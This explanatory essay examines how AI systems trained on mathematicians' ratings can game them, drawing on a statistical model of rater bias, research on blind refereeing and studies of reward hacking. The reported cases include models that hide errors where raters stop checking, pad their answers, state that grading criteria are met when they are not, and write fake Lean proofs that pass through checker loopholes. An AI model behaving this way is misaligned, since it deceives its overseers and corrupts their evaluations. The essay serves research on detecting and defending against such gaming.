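# Making mathematicians' ratings harder for a trained AI system to game

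## How can a system trained on mathematicians' ratings learn to game them?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains AI systems on people's judgments of their outputs. Developers have used it on language models for tasks that no program can mark reliably, such as summarising a text or answering an open question. Much mathematical work is of this kind. A mathematician can judge whether a proof is correct, whether the theorem was worth proving and whether the write-up helps a reader. Training can turn those judgments into scores and push the system towards outputs that get high ones.

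Training uses only the rating a mathematician gives, not the reasons for it, and reinforces whatever raises that rating. A better theorem raises it, but so might a confident tone or a gap in the argument that a tired referee misses.

Here, a rating is a mathematician's score or verdict on a piece of mathematics, and the reward is the number that the system is trained to increase. Gaming means raising the rating without raising the quality it should measure, and it need not be intentional. A system that pads its proofs because padded proofs scored well has gamed its raters, whether or not it has any internal representation of them.

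### The training loop

The system writes proofs or papers, usually several for each problem, and mathematicians rate a small sample of them. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, had five experts grade 435 AI-written competition proofs, and they describe such grading as accurate but slow and costly. Training requires scores for far more outputs, so developers fit a second model, the reward model, to the rated sample to predict the ratings of work that no mathematician has read. *Thinking Machines* (2025) raises the possibility of such a model for proofs, which would estimate structural coherence or even elegance.

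The reward model scores each new output, and an algorithm adjusts the system's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more probable. The adjusted system then writes new outputs and the cycle repeats, sometimes with new ratings and a refitted reward model. Best-of-n sampling is a simpler procedure that does not change the parameters. The system writes n outputs, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score.

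Errors can enter this loop when the reward model mispredicts the mathematicians' ratings or when the mathematicians misjudge the work. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) draws the same distinction by separating what the developer really wants, what people with limited time approve, and what the trained proxy predicts. A person can recognize and reject a bad output that exploits only the reward model, but one that exploits the raters' own weaknesses looks good to that person too. In the paper's experiments, whose raters were not mathematicians, ordinary training produced such outputs.

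### What laboratories have disclosed

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes the clearest published case of the full loop, in which experts' scores for proofs trained a verifier that then served as the reward model. Other published systems don't use mathematicians' scores. In *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025), the compiler for Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, gives a reward of 1 for a proof that passes and −1 otherwise. In *QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026), one AI model writes a marking scheme for each olympiad problem and another applies it. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) also relies on AI models to judge proofs.

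A training loop has also been published for significance, using citations instead of ratings. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) built some 720,000 pairs of papers from the same field and period, including mathematics, and trained a judge to pick the more cited paper in each pair. They then used the judge as the reward model for a second system that proposes research ideas. Their larger judge picked correctly on 89.7% of held-out mathematics pairs. That test used papers by human authors, so it doesn't show how accurate the judge is on ideas from a system trained to score well with it.

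Qu and colleagues describe the training pipelines behind the leading commercial systems as largely undisclosed. Journalists have shown that laboratories buy expert judgment through brokers. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports that one broker, Mercor, hired over 30,000 contractors in 2025 and that its clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes contractors who evaluate machine reasoning and grade outputs under confidentiality clauses. These workers include mathematicians. According to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, Bogdan Grechuk of the University of Leicester trains models for Surge AI, which supplies OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. However, the article describes him writing problems too hard for a model to solve, which is a different job from rating its proofs.

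It is not publicly known whether any of these companies trains on mathematicians' ratings of research-level work. It is also not known what scale such raters would use, how many of them would see each output, or whether they would know where it came from. In October 2026 the Simons Foundation, OpenAI and Anthropic committed $15 million in funding and resources to help mathematicians examine AI results, as Exame reported in *OpenAI destina US$ 5 milhões para estudar matemática produzida por IA* (2026). The announced uses are workshops and similar programmes, and do not include training AI systems.

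### Four things that a rating can measure

Mathematicians who call a paper good may mean several things by it, and a computer can check only part of one of them.

| Quality | What the rater judges | What a formal proof can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Whether the proof establishes the stated result | Whether every step follows; a person must still check that the formal statement matches the intended one |
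| Significance | How much the result matters to mathematics, including its later use | Nothing |
| Exposition | How the authors write and explain the mathematics | Nothing |
| Attribution | Whether earlier work gets accurate credit | Nothing |

A formal proof is written in a language such as Lean, which lets a computer check every step. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) calls the resulting signal absolutely reliable for correctness. This is close to right for the steps, but the check doesn't show whether the theorem is the intended one, so a flawless proof of a slightly different theorem also passes. Ma and colleagues add that automatic translation from ordinary mathematical prose into formal language remains brittle.

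OpenAI's release of AI mathematics on 6 October 2026 illustrates all four qualities. It contained 722 papers, largely the work of an unreleased model, on 372 groups of results. It is not publicly known whether mathematicians' ratings were used to train that model, so the release is evidence about what raters have to judge, not about gaming. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put the share with a complete Lean certificate at 42%, and noted four days after the release that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements match the original problems. OpenAI withdrew three papers over a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. The revisions were to proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, and Lean does not check citations.

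Exposition was poor in at least one case. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that a senior colleague of its author found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that he would have binned it as a journal editor. The article also describes a dispute over attribution, in which two mathematicians allege that OpenAI used their data and ideas for an earlier result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, which OpenAI denies. On significance, Leech and colleagues count 90 apparent proofs of problems on a list of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, but AI systems produced that ranking.

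A rule might stand in for human judgment of significance. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* considers a reward for proofs that differ from the common methods in the training data, but warns that it might reward wrong or merely longer proofs. A deeper and older objection comes from the geometer Bill Thurston, quoted by Bessis (2026) in *The fall of the theorem economy*, who held that mathematics produces clarity and understanding, not just theorems. On that view, training only on formal correctness leaves out most of what mathematicians value, and a developer who wants the rest has to go back to ratings.

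Mathematicians' ratings often combine several qualities into one overall score, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another. A well-written introduction, for example, may make a rater more lenient about a doubtful lemma. Checking the proof in Lean prevents this, provided that someone also checks that the formal statement matches the intended one, but training then pushes the system to raise its score through the qualities that Lean doesn't check.

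### A model of quality, bias and noise

Some arithmetic shows how much damage rating errors can do, and why more raters help less than one might hope. Suppose that the rating of an output is the sum of three terms:

rating = q + b + e

Here q is the quality of the output. The shared bias, b, is an error that every rater makes in the same direction on that output, for instance because its style makes it look better than it is. The noise, e, varies randomly from rater to rater. Averaging over many raters shrinks e towards zero but does not change b. Suppose the three terms are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, and a developer generates n outputs and keeps the best-rated one.

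How good is the winner, on average? The variance of the rating is the sum of the three variances. For normal variables, an output with rating r has expected quality r × var(q) / var(rating). Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove the corresponding formula for a reward model's score. The highest of n ratings is on average sd(rating) × m(n), where sd is the standard deviation and m(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. Putting the two together gives

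expected quality of the winner = m(n) × var(q) / sd(rating)

For n = 100, m(n) is about 2.51. With all three variances equal to 1, the results are these, in standard deviations of quality above an output chosen at random:

| Raters | sd(rating) | Expected quality of the winner | Expected shared bias of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 1.73 | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| Three raters, averaged | 1.53 | 1.64 | 1.64 |
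| Ten raters, averaged | 1.45 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Unlimited raters with the same bias | 1.41 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| One rater, no shared bias | 1.41 | 1.77 | 0 |
| No bias and no noise | 1.00 | 2.51 | 0 |

Selection still helps in every row, but with one rater the winner's rating is about 4.34, and only a third of that is quality. Even an unlimited number of raters would recover less than a third of the quality lost to the errors, and ten raters achieve most of that recovery. The last column shows that shared bias raises the winner's rating more, on average, with a large panel than with a single rater. This happens because, once the noise is gone, selection works more accurately on everything left in the rating, including the bias. Quality reaches the full 2.51 only when both bias and noise are removed.

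With Bayes' rule, the usual statistical remedy, the same output still wins here because the rule discounts every output by the same factor. *Embedded Agency* (2019) observes that the rule looks like an easy answer to a proxy that correlates imperfectly with its goal. In this example, it would usefully correct the winner's forecast from 4.34 to 1.45.

The equal variances are assumed for convenience, not measured from mathematicians' ratings. In the study by Ma and colleagues, after a calibration phase that aligned their judgments, experts who graded the same proof came within one point of each other on a scale from 0 to 7 in 87.5% of cases. This agreement suggests that the noise in their grades is modest, but it can't be used to estimate their shared bias, which could be any size.

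### Biases that training finds for itself

Gaming can be worse in training than in the model above, which fixes the outputs and their biases in advance and lets the developer choose among them. There, a higher rating always means higher expected quality, so choosing the top-rated output from a larger set never lowers expected quality. With 1,000 outputs instead of 100, the expected quality of the output a single rater scores highest rises from 1.45 to 1.87.

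Gao and colleagues found that real optimisation behaves differently. They used a large AI reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and then optimised language models against the smaller ones. The tasks were general instructions, not proofs. The large model's score rose at first and then fell, even as the small model's score kept rising. They point out that independent normal errors cannot produce this pattern. The distribution of the errors may be part of the explanation. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same sum of goal and error and shows that normal errors do little harm, whereas errors with a thick enough tail (a few enormous ones among many small ones) can make the top-rated items worse as their ratings rise.

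Gao and colleagues themselves attribute the problem mainly to a change in the outputs. A reward model may learn that longer answers are better, which is true of the ordinary answers it learned from. Optimisation then produces answers far longer than any in the rated sample, and the rule no longer holds for them. In terms of the earlier model, training creates new outputs as well as favouring those with a large b, and b can grow with every update in ways that nobody had thought to check.

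In the extreme case, the checker ignores part of the answer entirely. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports a toy task in which a language model had to replace digits by given rules, while an automatic checker looked only at the last two. Training started from demonstrations of which 30% were correct and another 30% were shortcuts that satisfied only the checker. Correct answers and shortcuts earned the same reward. By the end of training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the answers on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. An automatic checker is a crude stand-in for a mathematician, who would look at the other digits, but long proofs also have parts that few referees check.

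The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) collects reports of models that learned to add many correct but unnecessary steps to their reasoning, or to use hardly any, because a reward model gave such reasoning high scores. Their answers did not become more accurate. But gaming is not inevitable. In the QED-Nano project, an experienced evaluator from the team read a sample of the trained model's proofs and found no clear sign of it. However, only one person read the proofs, and the check compared their judgment with the AI grader used for testing, not the one that supplied the reward during training.

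Collecting fresh ratings is the natural remedy when a system's outputs have drifted away from the rated sample. Gao and colleagues calculate, under simplifying assumptions, that repeated rounds of new labels should reduce the damage from drift but not the damage from ordinary noise. They also say that their experiments do not capture labels that fail to match what people really want. In mathematicians' ratings, that mismatch is the bias the raters share, and asking the same mathematicians again will not remove it.

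### Where shared bias gets in

Bias can reach a rating through at least five channels, and each of them calls for a different protection.

- The source of the work. A rater who knows or guesses that a famous laboratory's system wrote a proof may mark it up, or down. Training cannot change where an output comes from, but it can favour outputs that look as if they came from somewhere else. Blinding, which hides such facts from raters, addresses this channel.
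- Hidden gaps. Raters have limited time and do not check every line, so a system gains if its errors sit where checking tends to stop. Adversarial refereeing gives someone the task of finding them, or pays for it.
- Prose. Good writing can lift the rating of a weak result, and bad writing can sink a strong one, as the binned paper suggests. It can also conceal: the evaluator in the QED-Nano project remarked that the concise style of a rival model, Nomos-1, can read elegantly but makes hidden mistakes harder to detect. Rating the result apart from its exposition is the corresponding protection.
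- Early impressions. A mathematician who judges significance in the week of publication has to go by what is visible then, such as the fame of the problem, and has no later use of the result to go by. Delayed judgment supplies some of it.
- Common background. Raters who learned the same mathematics in the same way may overvalue the same things. Diverse raters, and ways of combining ratings that use disagreement and do not average it away, are meant for this channel.

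The last of these may be the hardest to close. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) studied which theorems people single out in Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, by marking them as main results, listing them or naming them. A simple statistical model used features such as statement length, proof size and the range of subfields the proof draws on. It ranked a theorem marked as a main result above an unmarked one in 78% of pairs, and reached 83% for the lists and the names. A single set of weights shared across the three practices accounted for nearly all of the model's predictive power, and giving each subfield its own weights did not improve the predictions.

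These were choices among existing library theorems, not ratings of a trained system's output, and a deep proof that draws on many fields may well be a sign of an important theorem. But the common weights favour proofs that are long relative to their statements, and a system in training can lengthen a proof without making the theorem more significant. If mathematicians' ratings follow the same weights, adding an algebraist and a probabilist to the panel would not be enough to stop the system from doing this.

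## What evidence is there that expert raters can be misled?

The claim that raters can be misled could mean three things, and evidence for one does not establish the others. The weakest version is that raters err, accepting some wrong proofs and rejecting some right ones. A stronger version is that a system's writing makes its errors hard to see. The strongest, and the only one that describes gaming, is that training on ratings causes more of a system's mistakes to get past its raters. Testing this last version properly requires comparing the same system before and after training, using human raters and tasks whose right answers the experimenters already know.

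### Ratings before and after training

Wen and colleagues made this comparison in 2024 with two kinds of task. In the reading task, a language model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between a right answer and a tempting wrong one, then argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program to solve an algorithmic problem. The program counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

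The researchers trained the reading system in two ways, each with a different reward model. One imitated people's verdicts on similar answers and arguments, and the other imitated the preferences of visitors to ChatbotArena, a site where people compare two models' replies. The researchers had no large set of human verdicts on programs, so for programming they imitated the raters' habits instead. Raters in a pilot wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. This rule agreed with the raters' verdicts almost as well as the raters agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.63).

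The raters were competent but had little time. Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, rated answers for the reading task. They could see the passage and had three minutes per answer, but the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and would take roughly 15 minutes to read in full. Ten engineering and computer science students with Python experience rated the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. All raters earned more for correct verdicts, and none knew whether an output came from before or after training.

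| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model fitted to the task | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three settings. The last column covers only questions that the system got wrong both before and after training, so easier or harder questions can't explain the change. Laziness can't explain it either, because the programming raters spent slightly longer on the trained system's programs than on the earlier ones (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

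The raters' comments suggest why they missed the errors. Before training, an argument for a wrong answer might defend one choice at the start and the other at the end. After training, the arguments were more consistent, and their invented statistics and selective quotations were more convincing. Wrong programs became harder to read and could pass all three to five tests that a rater wrote. On one problem, the trained system's program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, against 58.3% for the earlier system's program, yet only the trained system's program passed all of the rater's tests.

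In a control experiment, the researchers rewarded correctness itself. The system became more correct, and raters' acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less. So the damage seems to come from rewarding what raters tend to approve, rather than from training itself.

### The dispute over the result

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found serious problems, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* During training, the reward models for the reading task never received the passage. The system itself received only the first few hundred tokens, and an AI model's check suggested that this was too little to determine the answer in 86–88% of cases. Training can improve little except persuasiveness when the system cannot find the right answer and the reward model cannot recognise it.

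The critics then reran one of the three settings, the reading task with the general reward model. They supplied the full text, used a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. They conclude that the missing text entirely explains the gaming in this setting. However, when they removed the text again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The original result therefore seems to depend on more than the missing text, perhaps on the choice of model.

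They did not repeat the human part of the study, so it is not known whether training made the system's remaining errors, which occur 28% of the time, more convincing to people.

The programming result has held up better. About a third of the problem statements were cut short, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. But the critics write that they would be "somewhat surprised" if such flaws explained most of the effect (*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong). That version includes a reply from the original authors, who say that cutting texts short is common in training software and that they withheld the passage to imitate raters with no time to check a long reference. The programming result still rests on ten raters and on a reward that simulated their habits.

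In research mathematics, the conditions that the critics call bugs could arise even in a setup that has none. A system may attempt a problem that is beyond it, and a reward model may be unable to tell a proof from a plausible failed attempt. The dispute involved no mathematics, so this is an inference from it, but it suggests that the risk is greatest on the hardest problems.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern outside mathematics. After a system was trained on feedback, more than 80% of its responses got the top rating, but it also used more empty rhetoric, unverified claims and two other kinds of misleading language on Marketplace, a shopping-style benchmark. The experiment measured misleading language rather than raters' mistakes, so it does not show whether the critics' corrected system would still fool people.

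### School mathematics in 45 seconds

In the closest test in mathematics, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained language models on school word problems. Their first experiment rewarded only correct final answers, which a program could check. The system got better at the problems, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution, became slower and less accurate.

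That training used no ratings, so it is evidence that a system's text can make errors hard to see, but not that training on ratings causes this. It also shows that a reward for correctness alone, such as one based on formal proofs, does nothing to keep a system's text readable.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained a small AI verifier to recognise correct solutions and a larger model to play two roles. The larger model earned the highest reward for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in its helpful role, and with incorrect solutions in its "sneaky" role. Over successive rounds, the flaws in the sneaky solutions became subtler, and the contractors caught fewer of them. The researchers warn that this human test was a pilot with design flaws. The training setup is also unusual, because developers would not normally reward a system for being wrong.

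The helpful solutions became more accurate over the rounds, and the contractors judged them more accurately and more quickly. Solutions that convince a small AI verifier therefore seem to convince people too, to some extent, whether the solutions are right or wrong. If this also held for mathematicians, a system could learn to mislead them by training against a reward model, even if no mathematician read its proofs during training.

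### Systems trained against AI graders

Most of the newer evidence from mathematics concerns AI graders rather than people. In one test, Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a system only for convincing an AI grader, called the verifier. They counted the attack as successful once fewer than 20% of the system's answers were correct. A verifier trained with a thousandth of the computing power used to train the system remained vulnerable for several rounds. One trained with a hundredth resisted every attack after the first round, at least within the 8,000 training steps the researchers allowed.

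*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports an experiment in which a small language model graded the answers of a system being trained on school mathematics problems. The grades rose sharply during training, while true accuracy peaked early. The system had learned to fill its answers with brackets and HTML tags. Standard methods of restraining the training prevented the worst of this behavior.

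*OPD Before RL* (2026) describes behaviour that a person would find harder to dismiss. Its AI grader marked responses against a list of criteria, and the system being trained increasingly stated that its response met them, even when the derivation or explanation was missing. The grader could still give such responses high scores. When the researchers told a grader to ignore these statements and quote supporting text for each criterion, the scores fell. A mathematician would ignore a row of brackets, but proofs normally include sentences claiming that a routine case has been checked, and a tired referee might well accept one that is false.

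A trained system can also game formal proof checking if the checking software is faulty. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes a system that writes proofs in Lean and that learned during training to write fake proofs that passed the checks. Its developers noticed an anomaly in training and traced it to loopholes in the open-source tools they used to check proofs. They built a stricter checker and resumed training from an earlier point, after which the system produced fewer fakes and a higher share of valid proofs.

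In each of these cases people eventually noticed, so none of them shows that experts would have been misled.

*DeepSeekMath-V2*, the system whose reward model learned from experts' scores, offers some evidence on the other side. Shao and colleagues had mathematical experts assess its highest-scoring proofs. The experts judged that it had completely solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and gave it 118 points out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam undergraduate competition. If the system had mainly learned to get high scores from its reward model without writing correct proofs, the experts' marks should have been much lower. However, these proofs came from a very large search in which the model checked each candidate 64 times, so they are not typical outputs. Experts who shared the original raters' weaknesses would also have missed the same errors.

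The team did find ways the training could go wrong. The AI verifier could earn full reward by predicting the right score for a flawed proof while inventing the faults. To prevent this, experts also scored the verifier's criticisms, and the team trained another model to check them. The proof writer tended to rate its own proofs as correct even when the verifier easily found flaws in them, so the team rewarded honest self-assessment. Automatic labels replaced the experts in the last two rounds of training. In quality checks, these labels agreed well with experts' judgments, but both could share a bias.

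In the QED-Nano project, Qu and colleagues saw the training reward and the scores on two separate proof benchmarks rise together. This is consistent with the proofs improving, but both graders were AI models, and the same bad proof could score well with both if they had similar weaknesses.

### Ratings of how interesting a problem is

Experimenters can count raters' mistakes about proofs because a proof is, at least in principle, either valid or not. They have no correct answers to check ratings of interest against, but they can test whether an AI model's ratings match people's, which matters if a reward model is to predict how interesting mathematicians would find a new problem.

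For *A Matter of Interest* (2025), Mishra, Machino and colleagues collected judgments from 63 crowd workers with college mathematics experience and from 48 participants in the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The crowd workers thought about each competition problem for at least a minute before rating its interest and difficulty from 0 to 100. The researchers asked 12 language models for the same ratings.

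The models predicted the crowd workers' mean ratings well. Their own mean ratings explained between 48% and 78% of the variation, while one half of the crowd explained 72% of the variation in the other half's mean ratings. The models were worse at reproducing the spread of people's opinions. On a measure of the distance between two sets of ratings, two halves of the crowd were 9.5 apart, whereas individual models were between 12.4 and 21.9 from the crowd. Pooling carefully chosen models reduced the distance to about 9.1.

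The models' ratings of interest also closely tracked their ratings of difficulty. In the reasoning models, one accounted for at least 90% of the variation in the other, compared with 47% for a typical person. A system trained to get high interest ratings from such a model could therefore succeed by making its problems harder, even if nobody found them more interesting. The study did not train a system in this way, and none of its groups consisted of research mathematicians, so it identifies only a weakness that a trained system might exploit.

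### How far the results carry over to mathematicians

Research mathematicians differ from the raters in these experiments in expertise, in the time they can take and in what they read. Their expertise should make them harder to mislead. Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to judge the quality of research from two abstracts, one of which had an extra sentence containing a meaningless equation. Participants tended to rate the abstract with the equation more highly, but not if their degrees were in mathematics, science, technology or medicine. Mathematics seems to impress people most when they are least able to check it. However, the abstracts came from anthropology and sociology, and a number theorist reading a long proof in geometry may be easier to impress than this result suggests.

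Studies of how mathematicians read proofs suggest that they read carefully but can still make mistakes. Weber (2008), in *How Mathematicians Determine If an Argument Is a Valid Proof*, observed eight mathematicians and found that they used informal arguments and examples as well as formal reasoning, and that they checked a proof differently depending on whether a student or a mathematician had written it. These habits are sensible, but a step can hold in every example a reader tries and still lack a proof. Inglis and Alcock (2012), in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, recorded the eye movements of mathematicians and undergraduates. The mathematicians spent a smaller share of their time on the surface features of a proof and moved back and forth more between consecutive lines, apparently to work out why one followed from the other. They still sometimes disagreed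 about whether a short proof was valid, so some of them must have been wrong unless they were applying different standards. People wrote the proofs in both studies, so neither study provides evidence about the effects of training an AI.

Time is the other obvious difference. For *QEDBENCH* (2026), 48 evaluators with doctoral-level training in mathematics or theoretical computer science spent more than 1,000 hours grading AI-written proofs at university level. They worked only on problems from their own fields and had to mark where each error occurred. Two of them graded each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements. This process would often catch errors that a freelancer misses in three minutes. But a developer who wants more ratings for the same money will be tempted to allow less time for each.

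Even careful grading projects can't measure how often experts are misled, because most define the right grade as the one experts give. Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, call expert grading the gold standard for proofs and treat their AI grader as only a reasonable proxy for it. This makes sense for testing AI graders, but it leaves no way to detect errors the experts missed.

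One way to test graders is to plant known errors in proofs. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) took correct solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and inserted subtle errors, each designed to lower the score by a particular number of points. Two people graded the 48 altered solutions with little systematic bias. This suggests that careful graders can handle subtle errors in olympiad proofs. New research is harder to judge because it has no marking scheme or model solution.

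The best evidence about research-level work is testimony. In the first round of First Proof, a test devised by 11 mathematicians, AI systems had a week to prove ten lemmas from the team's unreleased papers. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that five of OpenAI's proofs and six of Google DeepMind's appeared to be correct, although experts disagreed about one of Google's. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, who was not on the team, said that the models also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". He described models that overstated a known result when citing it, or buried a crucial mistake in a tedious calculation. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford, who was on the team, said that the round had taught them how difficult checking can be, partly because the models make mistakes that no human who understood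 the terms would make.

There is good evidence that research mathematicians make mistakes when they judge proofs. AI-written text plausibly makes errors harder for them to see, and experienced mathematicians report that it does, but the studies above did not compare AI-written proofs with human-written ones of similar difficulty. The direct evidence that training on ratings makes the problem worse comes from freelancers and students judging other material, and part of it is disputed. Neither these studies nor First Proof tested how well research mathematicians judged a system's proofs before and after it was trained on their ratings.

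## What does blind refereeing hide, and what does it leave visible?

Blinding protects against bias about where a work came from. In journals, single-blind review hides the referee's name from the author, and double-blind review also hides the author's name from the referee. With machine-written mathematics, an organiser might hide other facts too, each of which can bias a referee in a different way.

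| Hidden fact | Bias that hiding it removes | What can still reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The author's name | Trust or suspicion based on the person's earlier work | The topic, the citations, a preprint online |
| The institution | Deference to a famous university or company | The same clues, once they identify the author |
| Which AI system wrote the work | Expectations based on the system's reputation, and feelings about its developer | Habits of wording and layout |
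| Whether a human or a machine wrote it | General trust or distrust of machine-written mathematics | Odd phrasing, missing figures, invented references |
| The referee's identity | Fear of offending someone, and the chance to tailor work to a known referee's tastes | Opinions and grievances in the report |

Reputation matters less in training than in a contest between systems. In a contest, a famous name that adds half a point to one system's ratings can change the ranking. In training, the outputs usually all come from the same system and only their scores relative to each other matter, so a name that added the same amount to every rating would change nothing. A name does harm if it raises some ratings more than others, and there is evidence from mathematicians that names have this effect.

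### Authority and mathematical arguments

Inglis and Mejia-Ramos (2009), in *The effect of authority on the persuasiveness of mathematical arguments*, asked research mathematicians to rate how persuasive they found three short arguments, from 0 to 100. For each argument, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos randomly chose whether a participant saw its source. One was a heuristic argument by Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, that the digits of π contain a million sevens in a row. Another was a picture that J. E. Littlewood offered as the only proof needed of a theorem about fixed points. The third was a formal proof by induction from a textbook.

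The second experiment replaced the textbook proof with a harder one by George Pólya, in case the original was too easy or its source too obscure. The third used the original arguments again, with a more precise question about how far the argument alone persuaded people that the claim was true. The mean ratings, first without the source and then with it, were as follows.

| Experiment | Heuristic argument | Picture | Formal proof |
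|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (190 mathematicians) | 35.8, 45.9 | 36.1, 53.4 | 82.2, 80.3 |
| 2 (71 mathematicians) | 27.8, 40.0 | 39.8, 63.5 | 78.7, 78.7 |
| 3 (214 mathematicians) | 24.2, 35.8 | 36.2, 47.6 | 90.4, 83.9 |

A famous name added 10 to 12 points to the heuristic argument and 11 to 24 points to the picture. It added nothing to the formal proofs, and the apparent drop in the third experiment was not statistically significant.

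To explain the pattern, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos suggest that the source of an argument matters only to readers who are still uncertain after reading it. One participant reasoned that a reputable mathematician would have mentioned any evidence against the claim. That is reasonable to assume about an honest expert, but not about a system trained on ratings, because training rewards the system for leaving out whatever would lower its score.

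The formal proofs in these experiments were short enough for a mathematician to check completely. If the explanation is right, names would also sway readers of proofs too long or difficult to check in the time available, although the experiments did not test this. Many machine-written proofs of research-level results are that long or difficult. Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos (2014) argue that mathematicians sometimes become highly convinced of a claim on authority, and sometimes are not fully convinced by a proof they have read.

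A trusted name could distort training. In the first experiment, the formal proof scored 46 points more than the picture when participants saw no sources, but only 27 points more when they did. This comparison is rough because the two arguments concern different theorems and have different authors. Still, if the name of a respected AI system worked like Littlewood's, showing it would reduce the reward for turning a sketch into a proof, and hiding it would restore that reward.

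### Names in peer review

Experiments on peer review deal with whole papers, but the ones described here come from outside mathematics, and people wrote all the papers.

In *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) studied 500 papers submitted to a computer science conference. They randomly split the reviewers into two groups, only one of which could see authors' names and affiliations, and assigned each paper two reviewers from each group. They used the blinded reviewers' scores as a measure of quality, and estimated how much an author's name added to the chance of a favourable score from reviewers who could see it.

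A famous author multiplied a paper's odds of a favourable score by 1.63, and an author at a top university multiplied them by 1.58. An author at Google, Microsoft, Yahoo! or Facebook multiplied them by 2.10, which would raise a one-in-four chance to about 41%. That effect was equivalent to improving the paper's quality by 0.92 standard deviations. The estimates have two main weaknesses. Reviewers had bid for the papers they wanted, so those who saw names may have chosen papers for different reasons from those who didn't. The names also appeared only on the conference website, not on the papers themselves, which may have made the effect look smaller than it is.

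In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) varied the name shown on a single finance paper, which a Nobel laureate and an early-career researcher had written together. According to the news report *Reviewers award higher marks when a paper's author is famous*, they randomly gave 313 reviewers, who had agreed to review the paper without seeing a name, a version that listed the laureate, the novice or nobody. Of the reviewers who saw only the laureate's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw only the novice's. So the famous name helped the paper and the unknown name hurt it. The effect is very large, but it comes from one paper, and another might have given a different figure.

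Other experiments have had less clear results. Tomkins and colleagues describe a study of 1,498 papers at the *American Economic Review*. Blinding made no significant difference to authors at the top and bottom institutions, but those in the middle did better when reviewers knew who they were. Inglis and Mejia-Ramos cite a trial in medicine that found no effect of names. They speculate that strict reporting standards leave medical reviewers less uncertain, and so less influenced by names. If so, a referee asked a precise question about a proof should need blinding less than one asked for a general impression.

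Blinded referees also often disagree with each other. Scores from two blinded reviewers of the same conference paper correlated at only 0.38, so a single blinded rating would still be very noisy.

### How often referees can guess

Mathematics journals have traditionally let referees see authors' names. Tomkins and colleagues cite an analysis arguing that this is more common in the natural sciences, while the softer sciences more often hide the names. Hiding them would be of limited use in mathematics, because many mathematicians post a preprint before they submit a paper, and a referee can find it by searching for the title. The American Economic Association announced in 2011 that it would give up double-blind review, partly because anonymity was hard to maintain.

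Even without a preprint, a referee may be able to tell who wrote a paper. Tomkins and colleagues report work by Hill and Provost in which software identified who wrote blinded papers with 40–50% accuracy, rising to 80% for authors with at least 100 earlier publications. Human referees may do better or worse. If half of a paper's referees recognise its source, and this sways them as much as a printed name would, blinding removes only half of the average bias. The company effect at the conference would then fall from 0.92 standard deviations to 0.46.

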